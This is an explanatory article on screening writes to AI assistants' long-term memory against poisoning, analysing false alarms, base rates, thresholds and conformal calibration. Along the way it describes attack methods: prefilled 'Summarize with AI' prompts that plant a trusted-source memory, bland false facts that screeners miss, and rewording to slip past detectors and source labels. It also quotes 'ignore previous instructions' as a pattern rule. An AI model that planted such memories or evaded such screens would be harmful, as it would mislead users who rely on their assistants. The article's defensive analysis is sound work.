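# False alarms, base rates and delay in screening every write to AI memory

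## What happens when an assistant saves a memory, and what a screener can do

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot run on large language models, which by themselves keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers have therefore added long-term memory, which lets the assistant save short notes about its user, like a diet, a job or a preferred writing style, and read them back in later sessions. Saving a new or changed note is called a memory write. A saved note can affect conversations weeks later. In memory poisoning, an attacker exploits this by getting a false or malicious note stored.

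One defence is a screener, which automatically checks each candidate entry before the assistant stores it. Nearly every write is harmless, so a screener mostly checks entries it should let through. Whether it is usable depends largely on how many false alarms it raises on those entries and how much delay and computation it adds to every write.

### Two entries, from conversation to later use

Suppose a user mentions "I am vegetarian" while asking about recipes. In another session, the same user clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a blog. The button opens the assistant with a prefilled prompt, which contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the blog "as a trusted source for citations". Microsoft (2026) collected real prompts of this kind from links in email traffic, and lists hidden text in web pages, documents and emails as another way to plant such memories.

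Both remarks go through the same process. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical version. After each exchange, a language model reads the new message and the reply, along with a summary of the conversation so far and the ten previous messages, and extracts facts that seem worth keeping. It extracts "The user is vegetarian" from the recipe chat, and it can extract "this blog is a trusted source for citations" from the other one.

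The system then compares each extracted fact with the ten most similar stored memories, and the model picks one of four operations: add the fact, update an existing entry, delete an entry that the new fact contradicts, or do nothing. An attacker could also exploit deletion, since a false entry ("the user eats meat again") could remove a true one and take its place.

The database stores the text of the entry and its embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the user asks for dinner ideas a month later, the system computes the embedding of the question, fetches the entries with the closest embeddings and gives them to the model with the question, and the assistant leaves out the chicken. When the user asks where to read up on some subject, the same step can fetch the entry about the blog, and the assistant then favours the blog. Plain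 similarity ranking does not depend on who supplied an entry.

Extraction filters out little. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, sent malicious emails and calendar invitations to five memory systems, each tested with four language models. On average, about 98% of the planted content reached memory. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, the two systems that rewrite material before saving it, fell below 100%, because the rewriting sometimes garbled the attack.

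### Where a defence can act

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, distinguishes three points at which a defence can intervene. A write-time check examines the claim about the blog when it arrives. A read-time check examines it each time the assistant retrieves it. An act-time check runs when the assistant is about to act on it, such as by sending an email.

Screening memories when they are written is attractive partly because it happens before any harm, and partly because each entry needs only one check. Over three runs of the same five conversations in Bhowmik's experiment, a write-time detector made 2,250 decisions, one for each conversation turn. A read-time filter made 7,650, because it checked ten memories for every question asked. The ratio would be lower for a user who tells an assistant a lot and asks it little. The write-time detector also had more information. It saw the whole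 turn and who was speaking, while the read-time filter saw only a short extracted string, without the question or the original turn. Read-time checks don't have to be this limited. The retrieval screen that Torres and colleagues built sees the user's current question, and can see labels for source and risk.

*MemPoison* (2026) describes how checking early limits the evidence to the candidate record, its source channel and the current contents of memory. A write-time defence must therefore admit or refuse a plausible entry without information about which other entries it will later combine with. For example, "The accounts team has a new address" may do nothing until memory also contains "forward invoices to the accounts team".

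Act-time checks have the most information about consequences, but they work better against some attacks than others. The entry about the blog only slants the wording of an answer and never triggers a payment or an email, so a check that guards the assistant's tools would not run.

A developer can screen at more than one point. With Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model that Torres and colleagues tried as a judge, their strictest write-time policy let in 77% of the planted messages. With a retrieval screen added, about 20% of attacks went on to change what the agent did. The first figure measures entry into memory and the second measures final effect, so the gap overstates the retrieval screen's contribution, but the screen clearly helped.

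### The verdicts open to a screener

A screener can let the assistant store an entry, redact part of it, quarantine it, ask the user, or reject it. Research systems mostly either store or reject. Bhowmik's detector blocks a turn or lets it through, and the write-time policies of Torres and colleagues admit or reject. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) develops and tests Aegis, an open-source memory layer with a small step in between. Aegis rejects a write when its language-model stage is at least 0.8 confident that the text is an attack. At lower confidence, it can attach a warning flag without changing what happens to the entry.

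Redaction would keep "the user read an article on this blog" and drop the part about trust. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, recommends automated redaction, but to remove personal data rather than to stop attacks. Quarantine means holding an entry out of use until something checks it. (Bhowmik uses the word more broadly, for any turn a defence blocks and any memory it drops.) Du sketches something similar, a buffer that holds new memories on probation until the system verifies them again and moves them to long-term storage. Du proposes this mainly to keep memory accurate, and leaves open how long probation should last and what to do when the buffer fills up.

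Asking the user would probably work well against the blog, since someone who only wanted a summary would be surprised by the question "Save this blog as a trusted source?" Copilot offers a weaker check by letting users view and delete memories after they are saved, which only helps if they think to look.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on the screener's verdict. If the screener rejects "I am vegetarian", the user finds out when the assistant suggests chicken, and has no easy way to trace the cause. If it quarantines the memory instead, the mistake causes a delay. If it asks the user, answering takes a few seconds, but the question is probably useless by the fiftieth time, when people have stopped reading before they click.

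### The common kinds of screener

Four kinds of screener recur in the literature:

- Pattern rules search the text for fixed phrases; Bhowmik's set has eight, for wording such as "ignore previous instructions".
- A small trained classifier is a compact language model that has learned from labelled examples to score how closely a text resembles an attack.
- An outlier test on embeddings measures where a candidate lies in relation to other texts and flags it if ordinary entries rarely lie there.
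- A language model as judge receives the candidate with a written prompt and returns a verdict, or a set of scores from which ordinary code computes one.

Rules are easy to follow, but harmless text can trigger them. Microsoft suggests that security teams search for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words like "remember", "trusted source" and "in future conversations". That makes sense for links, but a rule that flagged "remember" in memory writes would also catch "remember that I am vegetarian". Flagging harmless text because it contains words typical of attacks is called over-defense.

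The outlier test is less intuitive, because it may flag an entry for fitting too well. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) builds on the observation that a planted entry has to lie close to the user's questions to be retrieved. The screener compares a candidate's embedding with those of recent questions, and its score is the average of its highest similarity to any one question and its mean similarity to all of them. The screener scores a set of entries known to be harmless in the same way, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It rejects the candidate if its score exceeds μ + κσ, where the operator chooses κ. If harmless entries average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then κ = 2 puts the cut-off at 0.40.

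A legitimate memory is also close to the user's questions. If someone asks about food every day, "I am vegetarian" will score high on the same scale, so the cut-off has to be high enough to let it through. Gowda also found that attackers can evade the test by replacing words with synonyms.

### Counting a screener's errors

The cut-off in that example is a threshold, the score above which a screener flags an entry. Flagging here covers every verdict except plain storage. Suppose a screener scores 1,000 writes, 10 of them poisoned, with these invented results:

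| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all writes that are poisoned, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned writes that the screener flags, here 8 in 10, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless writes that it flags, here 99 in 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged writes that are poisoned. It is only 8 in 107, about 7.5%, mainly because attacks are rare.

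With a higher threshold, the same screener might flag 6 of the poisoned entries and 10 of the harmless ones. Recall then drops to 60% and the FPR to about 1%, while precision rises to 37.5% (6 of 16). Each pair of recall and FPR is an operating point, and changing the threshold moves the screener from one to another. A recall figure is nearly useless without its FPR. For example, the experiments in *MemPoison* include a control that rejects every write, which makes both its recall and its FPR 100%.

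### Poison that gives an order and poison that is merely false

All of this assumes that a poisoned entry contains something the screener can score. How much it contains depends on the kind of poison. Some entries carry an instruction, such as "copy this address on all client emails", while others are only false statements.

Karunanidhi tested plain false statements using LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the answers to questions inside long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote a wrong answer and three short, ordinary-looking exchanges that asserted it. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the number is 15 in the planted exchange. These 360 entries made up 1.2% of the stored material and cut the assistant's accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300.

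Aegis screened all 360 writes and refused none. The same screener had a recall of 0.832 on indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in material that an assistant reads. That figure somewhat overstates its ability to detect such instructions, because a stage that looks for passwords and keys, not instructions, flagged 155 of the 250 test attacks. Still, the gap between the two results is large, and Karunanidhi had no incentive to make Aegis look bad.

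Karunanidhi argues that a better detector would not help if it works from the text alone. Nothing in the text of "You have 15 playlists" or "You have 20 playlists" shows which is correct, and a screener that already had the right number would not need the memory. The test covered only one system, so the wider claim rests on this argument, which is hard to fault for statements as bland as these.

Torres and colleagues found a similar drop with attacks that were less bland. They wrote two versions of each attack, one commanding and one polite or merely descriptive, and asked a GPT model to look for prompt injection. It caught 85% of the commanding versions and 6% of the others.

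A screener can do better if it uses more than the text. In one policy that Torres and colleagues tested, a language model scores each candidate entry from 0 to 1 on origin (o), trust (r), type (t) and usefulness (u). Ordinary code then computes a usefulness score U = 0.6u + 0.4r and a vulnerability score V = t × (1 − o), and admits the entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. On their scale, an instruction has type 1.0, a preference 0.5 and a fact 0.0. A user's own statement has origin 1.0, and an email from an untrusted sender 0.2.

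If the judge rates "I am vegetarian" moderately useful (0.5) and highly trustworthy (1.0), the statement gets U = 0.7 and V = 0 and is saved. An instruction from an untrusted email gets V = 0.8 and is rejected. If the instruction is reworded as a fact, V falls to 0 whoever sent it, and only the usefulness test can keep it out. The blog's prompt arrives in the user's own turn, so a judge that takes it for the user's statement will also compute V = 0.

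This policy let in between 70% and 84% of the descriptive attacks when a Gemini model was the judge. Under a stricter policy, where the judge is asked directly whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour, the average share let in fell to 15% on the three stronger models. So a screener that considers source and consequences can catch false statements. But it detects risk rather than falsity, and a true change of address from an outside client would score much the same as a false one. The attackers in these tests also did not try to adapt to the defence.

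When the check happens also matters. Bhowmik's write-time defences check the conversation turn before extraction, when the blog's prompt still contains the command to remember. Those in *MemPoison* check the finished record, and by then extraction may have turned the command into a plain statement that the blog is a trusted source, which is harder to detect.

A screener can also check new entries against existing memories, since a false entry may contradict a true one already in the store. The strictest policy from Torres and colleagues scores candidates for contradictions. But people change their diets and open new playlists, which is why Mem0 deletes old entries that new ones contradict. A screener that blocked every contradiction would stop the false playlist count, but it would also stop a true update that a vegetarian has started eating fish.

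## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Even a screener that handled all of these cases fairly well would raise mostly false alarms, because poisoned writes make up such a small share of the writes it checks. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect.

### From recall and false positive rate to precision

Let π be the base rate. Out of N writes, πN are poisoned, and the screener flags πN × recall of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags (1 − π)N × FPR of those. To get precision, divide the flagged poisoned entries by all flagged entries. N cancels, which leaves:

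precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose, for illustration, that an assistant's users generate 10 million memory writes a day, that 100 of these are poisoned (a base rate of 1 in 100,000), and that the screener has a recall of 80%. Suppose also that its FPR is 0.4%, the share of harmless conversation turns that Bhowmik's write-time detector blocked. The screener then flags 80 poisoned entries and 0.4% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 40,000. Its precision is 80 in 40,080, or about 0.2%, so there are about 500 false alarms for every real one.

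A flag is still strong evidence. When an entry is flagged, the odds that it is poisoned rise by a factor of recall / FPR, here 0.8 / 0.004 = 200. But the odds start at 1 to 99,999, so after a flag they are only about 1 to 500.

For half the alarms to be real, the screener could raise only 80 false alarms a day. That requires a false positive rate of about 8 in a million, 500 times lower than 0.4%.

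Better recall hardly changes precision. If the screener caught all 100 poisoned entries, precision would rise from 0.20% to 0.25%. Halving the FPR would raise it to 0.40%, and the FPR has room to fall by a factor of hundreds, while recall can't go above 100%. Recall still matters because perfect recall would stop the 20 attacks a day that now get through, a benefit that precision doesn't measure.

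With recall fixed at 80%, precision depends on the base rate and the FPR as follows:

| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.4% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% | FPR 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 67% | 89% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 17% | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.79% | 2.0% | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.20% | 0.79% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.79% | 7.4% |

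If attacks become ten times rarer, the FPR has to fall about tenfold to keep the same precision. With perfect recall, the 44% entries would become 50%, and the small ones would rise by a quarter.

Tests of detectors tend to hide this because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, looked at eleven evaluations of systems that search an agent's record of actions for signs that an attacker has taken it over. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless cases, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the cases. They also trained their own detectors, one of which had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless session 87.9% of the time. At its chosen threshold, this detector had a recall of 77% and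 an FPR of 19%. Its precision would be 80% on a test set that was half attacks, but 7.6% at a 2% attack rate and 0.4% at a 0.1% attack rate. The AUROC is the same in all three cases because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

A much better detector has the same problem at somewhat lower attack rates. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a fine-tuned classifier for prompt injection with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.98 on held-out data. Its precision is 89% when one input in ten is an attack, but 7% when one in a thousand is. At the running example's rate of 1 in 100,000, the same error rates would give a precision below 0.1%. These figures come from applying the formula to measured error rates, so they assume that recall and FPR stay the same in real use, which is probably optimistic for both.

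### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

People in computer security encountered this problem decades ago. An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network's logs and raises an alarm when activity resembles a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

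Axelsson's introductory example is a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

The calculation for intrusion detection imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Axelsson assumed that:

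- the site produces 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day;
- it suffers two attempted intrusions a day, and each affects ten records;
- one security officer, who probably has other duties, handles all the alarms.

Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With a false positive rate (FPR) of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught every intrusion would have a precision of 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision would be 58%. At an FPR of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and precision would be at most about 2%.

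Whether 58% is good enough depends on how many false alarms the officer will tolerate. A year later, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson reported finding no experiments on how many security staff tolerate. He relied instead on research on operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. He concluded that a usable detector needs an FPR on the order of 1 in 100,000 per event, or lower.

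Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, and those that looked for unusual behaviour did worst. A few others came close, though it was unclear whether their results would hold on a real network. Axelsson acknowledged that the probabilities were subjective, and that showing detectors can't meet the requirement would take as much work as showing that they can.

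Axelsson also did the calculation for unflagged entries. In the running example, 20 of the 9.96 million unflagged writes are poisoned, or about 1 in 500,000. Because attacks are rare, the rate would be only 1 in 100,000 even without a screener.

### What carries over to memory writes

The formula applies to any detector of rare events, so it also applies to screening memory writes. The base rates are similar too (2 in 100,000 for Axelsson and 1 in 100,000 in the running example), but this means little because both are assumptions.

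Axelsson's security officer mostly has no counterpart in memory screening. Nobody will read 40,000 alarms a day, and nobody has to if the screener rejects or quarantines entries automatically. The false alarms are spread over many users, each of whom occasionally loses a memory. Low precision therefore matters less than how many false alarms each user gets and how much harm each one does. If the screener asks users to judge flagged entries instead, Axelsson's concern returns, because each user then has the officer's job and less motivation to do it well.

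The unit of counting is also different. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event and left the right grouping as an open question. A memory attack may take up several writes, as in Karunanidhi's experiment, where each false answer came in three separate exchanges. The screener needs to catch only one of the three if that flag leads the developer to the others, but it must catch all three if it judges each entry alone.

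Memory systems, like Axelsson's officer, could wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* models how long a defender should wait. In its simulations, a simple waiting rule did better than several policies common in practice, including acting after a fixed number of alarms. A memory system could do something similar by quarantining a flagged entry until there is more evidence, such as a second flagged write from the same web page. This helps only if more evidence tends to arrive, and it often won't for a one-off remark about a user's diet.

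### What one user would notice

The same FPR looks very different from the user's side. Suppose a user's assistant makes 20 writes a day, or 7,300 a year. This is probably high for ChatGPT's saved memories. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 2,050 memories in histories donated by 80 ChatGPT users, all with at least 90 days of active use. The memories belonged to 65 of the users, which is about 32 each, or at most around 130 a year. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found even fewer among 1,057 users, with 7,051 memory updates across 1.09 million prompts, or roughly one for every 150 prompts. But a system like Mem0, which looks for facts after every exchange, could easily make 20 writes a day for an active user, and a screener that checks conversation turns instead of finished entries could easily make 20 checks.

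| FPR | False alarms at 20 writes a day | False alarms at 130 writes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 a year | 1.3 a year |
| 0.4% | 29 a year | one every 2 years |
| 0.1% | 7 a year | one every 8 years |
| 0.01% | one every 16 months | one every 77 years |
| 0.001% | one every 14 years | one every 770 years |

A false alarm rate of 0.4% looks far too high by Axelsson's standard, but it means that a heavy user has a legitimate memory rejected or questioned every week or two, and a light user hardly ever does. A developer who asks users about flagged entries could probably accept that rate for light users. Silent rejection is harder to assess, because most users wouldn't know what they had lost. In both studies, users had explicitly asked for fewer than 5% of the memories, and ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked.

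Low precision is a problem even for the heavy user if the screener prompts the user about each write it flags. If 1 in 100,000 writes is poisoned, this person's assistant would receive a poisoned write about once in 14 years, and the screener would flag one about once in 17. In those 17 years, it would also prompt the user about some 500 harmless memories, and the user would have stopped reading the prompts long before one concerned a poisoned write.

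### Base rates differ by source

That calculation assumes poisoned writes are spread evenly across users and kinds of content, but they aren't. An assistant saves what the user types, but also content from web pages, emails and tool output, where a stranger can plant something much more easily. A screener that knows an entry's source channel, like the write-time defences in *MemPoison*, could take this into account.

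This example illustrates the effect by splitting the 10 million writes by source, again with invented numbers. Users' own words account for 9.5 million writes, of which 5 are poisoned. Outside content accounts for the other 500,000, of which 95 are poisoned. Recall is 80% and FPR is 0.4% for both sources.

| Source | Writes | Poisoned | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
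| User's own words | 9,500,000 | 5 | 4 | 38,000 | 0.01% |
| Outside content | 500,000 | 95 | 76 | 2,000 | 3.7% |
| All | 10,000,000 | 100 | 80 | 40,000 | 0.2% |

The average of 0.2% describes neither source. A developer who screened only outside content would miss 4 more attacks a day and avoid 38,000 false alarms, which looks like a very good trade. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes (2026)*, about defences against fake voices on phone calls, similarly recommends checking only at high-value moments, such as before a large transfer, because this raises the effective base rate. It also recommends reporting precision for a range of base rates, and separately wherever base rates differ. For memory, the high-value cases might be entries that name a payee, an address or a trusted source.

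Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search flagged 20,350 pages, and a partly manual check confirmed that 9,676 of them contained instructions aimed at an AI system. That is a base rate of about 8 per million pages, and the search wrongly flagged about 9 per million. Precision was a little under one half, similar to the running example with an FPR of 8 in a million.

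So an FPR that low is possible, at least for a list of fairly specific phrases on ordinary web pages. The drawback is lower recall, which nobody can calculate here because the count left out injections with other wording. Many of the confirmed injections also had nothing to do with memory, and some came from website owners trying to confuse automated visitors. By contrast, Google reported a scan of its own in April 2026 and described the number of false alarms as "overwhelming". Many came from research papers and articles about prompt injection.

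The base rate varies widely even among web pages. The confirmed pages in the study by Khodayari and colleagues came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, so the rate is close to zero on almost every site and high on a few.

The false positive rate (FPR) may also differ between sources, which can cancel the advantage of screening by source. If outside content contained more text that looks like instructions and the screener wrongly flagged 4% of it instead of 0.4%, precision there would fall from 3.7% to 0.4%. Differences of this size do occur. Among harmless prompts on topics close to security, the classifier that Shire and Kim tested flagged 37% from one public collection and under 5% from another. These inputs were deliberately difficult, so the rates are a poor guide to normal use, but they show how much the FPR can vary with the kind of text screened. Abbasi and colleagues found that,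 at a 2% attack rate, their detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them resembled attacks.

Source labels can also be wrong. Karunanidhi's system assigns trust by channel, ranking user turns above tool output, web content and messages from other agents. He stresses that a label doesn't show whether the content is true. He also discusses an argument by another researcher, Louck, that an attacker can get around such labels by having the agent summarise the planted text, so that it looks like the agent's own. "Summarize with AI" links are a simpler way around them, because they put the attacker's text in the user's own turn, which a screener that only checks outside content would never look at. If developers stopped screening user turns, attackers would use this route more, and the assumed 5 poisoned entries would no longer be a good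 guess.

*SAFE-Mem (2026)* tests a defence that withholds any memory derived from external content. The defence cut the share of successful attacks from 26.7% to 2.7% with one of two GPT models, and from 49.8% to 2.4% with the other. But the agent could then recall only 9.6% of what it should have remembered, because most of what users want remembered reaches the agent together with external material. An entry from a web page is more suspect than one the user typed, but it is still almost always harmless.

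### When attacks come in bursts

Base rates also change over time. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as finding a 32% rise in malicious injections on web pages between November 2025 and February 2026. In the running example, a rise of that size would increase precision only from 0.20% to 0.26%.

Precision is higher during a campaign. If a popular website adds a poisoned link and the number of poisoned writes jumps from 100 to 10,000 in a day, the base rate becomes 1 in 1,000 and precision rises to 17%. Precision rises even more for one person under attack. If 5 of someone's 20 writes on a given day are poisoned, more than 98% of the expected flags on that day are correct.

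This person doesn't know it, though, and because they see 29 false alarms a year, they will probably dismiss the real ones as well. Axelsson mentions an old piece of security lore that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. A developer, who can see a sudden cluster of flags with similar text or from the same site across accounts, can do better than an individual user. Counting flags by source doesn't require improving the screener.

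### Attackers who can try again

The calculations so far assume that each attack is a single attempt. At 80% recall, each attempt has a 20% chance of getting through. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a 49% chance of at least one success in three attempts and an 89% chance in ten. At 95% recall, the chance of at least one success in three attempts falls to 14%. An improvement in recall that barely changes precision can therefore matter a great deal against a persistent attacker. *BrowseSafe++ (2026)*, a benchmark for detecting injections in web pages, counts an adaptive attack as successful if any attempt reaches the goal, and reports the success rate on the first attempt separately.

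Retrying also makes an attacker easier to detect. Three independent attempts have a 99% chance of producing at least one flag. Two flags on writes from the same source would multiply the odds of an attack by 200 twice, raising its probability from 1 in 100,000 to about 29%, and a third flag would make an attack nearly certain.

Real errors are not independent, however, because a screener tends to give the same text the same verdict. Bhowmik's detector, for example, blocked the same three harmless turns in all three of its runs. Repeating a message word for word therefore helps an attacker little, and repeated flags on the same page are weak evidence that it is harmful. An attacker does better by rewording, and once one version gets through, it will probably get through again for other users. The attacker may not even need to reword poison that is merely false, which Karunanidhi's screener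 never caught.

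## How a blocking threshold is chosen, and what calibration can guarantee

The developer has to set a screener's threshold without knowing which entries are poisoned. They can either estimate how much harm each kind of error does and flag an entry when storing it would do more harm on average than flagging it, or cap the false positive rate at a level users will tolerate and accept the resulting recall.

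### Pricing the two errors

Suppose an entry has probability p of being poisoned. Storing it has an expected loss of p times the loss from a miss, and flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. Flagging therefore has the lower expected loss when the odds of poison, p / (1 − p), exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss.

By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before screening, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often poisoned entries get this score than harmless ones do. So the screener should flag an entry when

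likelihood ratio > ((1 − π) / π) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the first factor is 99,999. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 100. The rule will then flag some entries that have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being poisoned.

The weights assigned to false alarms and misses also determine whether a screener is worth using. Suppose a false alarm counts as 1 unit of loss and a miss as 1,000. In the running example, 100 attacks a day cause a loss of 100,000 units without a screener. With one, 40,000 false alarms and 20 misses cause a loss of 60,000. If a miss counts as only 100 units, the screener raises the daily loss from 10,000 to 42,000, and the developer should raise the threshold or turn the screener off. The screener breaks even when a miss counts 500 times as much as a false alarm.

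The base rate matters as much as the penalties assigned to each outcome. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, tested prompt-injection detectors that pass uncertain cases to a language model for review. For illustration, they assigned a penalty of 1 to a false alarm, 100 to a miss and 0.5 to a review. With at most 1% of attacks missed, their systems had an average penalty of about 1.35 to 1.39 per input. Blocking every input would have averaged only 0.12, because 88% of the inputs were attacks. If only 1 in 100,000 inputs were an attack, blocking everything would average about 1 per input, and blocking nothing would average 0.001. Lan and colleagues warn against applying their penalty figures to real use.

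### Why the prices are hard to fix

A poisoned memory can affect every later session, so the harm from missing one depends on how long it stays stored and how often the assistant retrieves it. In one of the attacks that Gowda tested, planted entries came up for 14% of the questions they targeted. At that rate, if questions are independent, there is about a 91% chance that at least one of 16 targeted questions retrieves a planted entry.

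Retrieval doesn't always do harm, however. GPT-4o-mini, answering in plain text, acted on none of those entries. It acted on 20% of the entries from a stronger attack, and on 48% when it had tools. A missed entry might do no harm, or it might put the wrong payee on a year's invoices.

The harm done by a false alarm depends on the screener's verdict, and the cost rule assumes that this harm stays the same from one false alarm to the next. That assumption fails when the screener asks the user to decide. Extra false alarms waste time and also reduce recall, because people stop reading the questions and then approve the poisoned entry too.

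Choosing a threshold is a little easier because only the ratio of the harm from a miss to the harm from a false alarm matters. But if a developer can't say whether a miss is 100 or 10,000 times as bad, the required likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 1,000 to 10.

### When low precision is acceptable

The cost rule doesn't include precision, and low precision is mostly not a concern when software handles the alarms automatically. If a false alarm only holds a memory back for a minute while a second check runs, 500 false alarms for each attack stopped may be well worth it.

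If we underestimate the harm of false alarms, we will choose a threshold that blocks too much. Quarantine does little harm only if the held entries are reviewed, because an entry that nobody ever checks is as good as deleted. Low average harm can also hide serious harm to a few people. Shire and Kim looked for thresholds that would keep false alarms low on harmless prompts about security while holding F1 at 0.95 or more. The best thresholds they found still flagged between 23% and 28% of those prompts, depending on the detector. At that rate, a security engineer could lose a quarter of their notes while most users noticed nothing.

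The argument also depends on the assumed base rate. If attacks are ten times rarer than in the running example, there are 5,000 false alarms for each attack stopped, and they are justified only if a miss does at least 5,000 times as much harm as a false alarm.

### Capping the false positive rate

With a cap on the false alarm rate, the developer only has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, without estimating the harm of a miss. If a heavy user with 7,300 writes a year should lose at most one memory a year to false alarms, the cap is 1 in 7,300, or about 0.014%.

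Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, set thresholds this way for a prompt-injection detector. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 examples, scored about 24,000 test examples with it, and computed recall and FPR at a range of thresholds. For each target FPR, they interpolated to find a threshold whose FPR was within 25% of the target. Their detector had far higher recall than earlier ones, the best of which caught 9.4% of attacks at an FPR of 0.1%.

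The table shows their recall at each cap. The other columns apply that recall to the running example, with a false alarm given a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of 1,000.

| FPR cap | Recall | Precision | False alarms a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 0.09% | 100,000 | 105,000 |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 0.18% | 50,000 | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 0.65% | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 0.94% | 5,000 | 57,000 |

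At these prices, having no screener costs 100,000 a day, and the version that catches 95% of attacks costs slightly more than that. The 0.1% FPR cap is the cheapest option, consistent with the cost rule. Relaxing the cap from 0.05% to 0.1% adds 17.8 percentage points of recall for 0.05 points of FPR, a likelihood ratio of 356. Relaxing it further to 0.5% gives a ratio of only 56, below the required 100.

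These recall figures are probably higher than recall on memory entries would be. Jacob and colleagues tested prompts, not memory entries, and chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure recall. They acknowledge this and recommend that others use separate validation data.

In later tests of other detectors, recall at a fixed cap on the false positive rate (FPR) depended heavily on the test material. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors at an FPR of 1%, and one of them caught 95% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2% in another. On the mixed test set of Lan and colleagues, recall at the same FPR ranged from 0.9% to 12.5%.

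### Conformal calibration, step by step

A threshold chosen on one sample of harmless entries can produce more false alarms on the next sample. Conformal calibration is a way of choosing it that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to language models that classify emails. For a memory screener, the steps would be:

1. Freeze the whole screener, including any prompt it uses.
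2. Collect n entries that are known to be harmless and played no part in training.
3. Score all of them.
4. When a new entry arrives, count how many of the n entries score at least as high, add 1, and divide by n + 1. The result is the entry's p-value.
5. Flag the entry if its p-value is at most α, the chosen cap.

With 999 calibration entries and a 1% cap on false alarms, the screener flags a new entry if at most nine of them score at least as high. If the new entry is harmless and comes from the same mix as the calibration entries, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of ranking in the top ten and being flagged is therefore 1%, or less if there are ties.

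The key assumption is that the calibration entries and later harmless entries are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would not change the probabilities. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution or about the attacks, and it does not guarantee any level of recall.

Bista and colleagues compared conformal calibration with the usual practice of choosing a threshold on validation data. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge and a target FPR of 1%, the usual threshold gave an FPR of 4.0% and the conformal threshold gave 0.8%. The conformal threshold also lowered recall from 93.8% to 87.5%.

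With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4% because the model returned only ten distinct scores. That left few possible thresholds, and lowering the threshold to the next one would have broken the cap. Averaging three varied answers produced a finer scale and raised recall to 73.2%. This problem is likely to affect any memory screener that asks a language model for a score.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give too high an FPR. With 100 calibration emails and a fine-tuned classifier, the FPR averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so some sets exceeded the 1% target. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000.

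### MemShield

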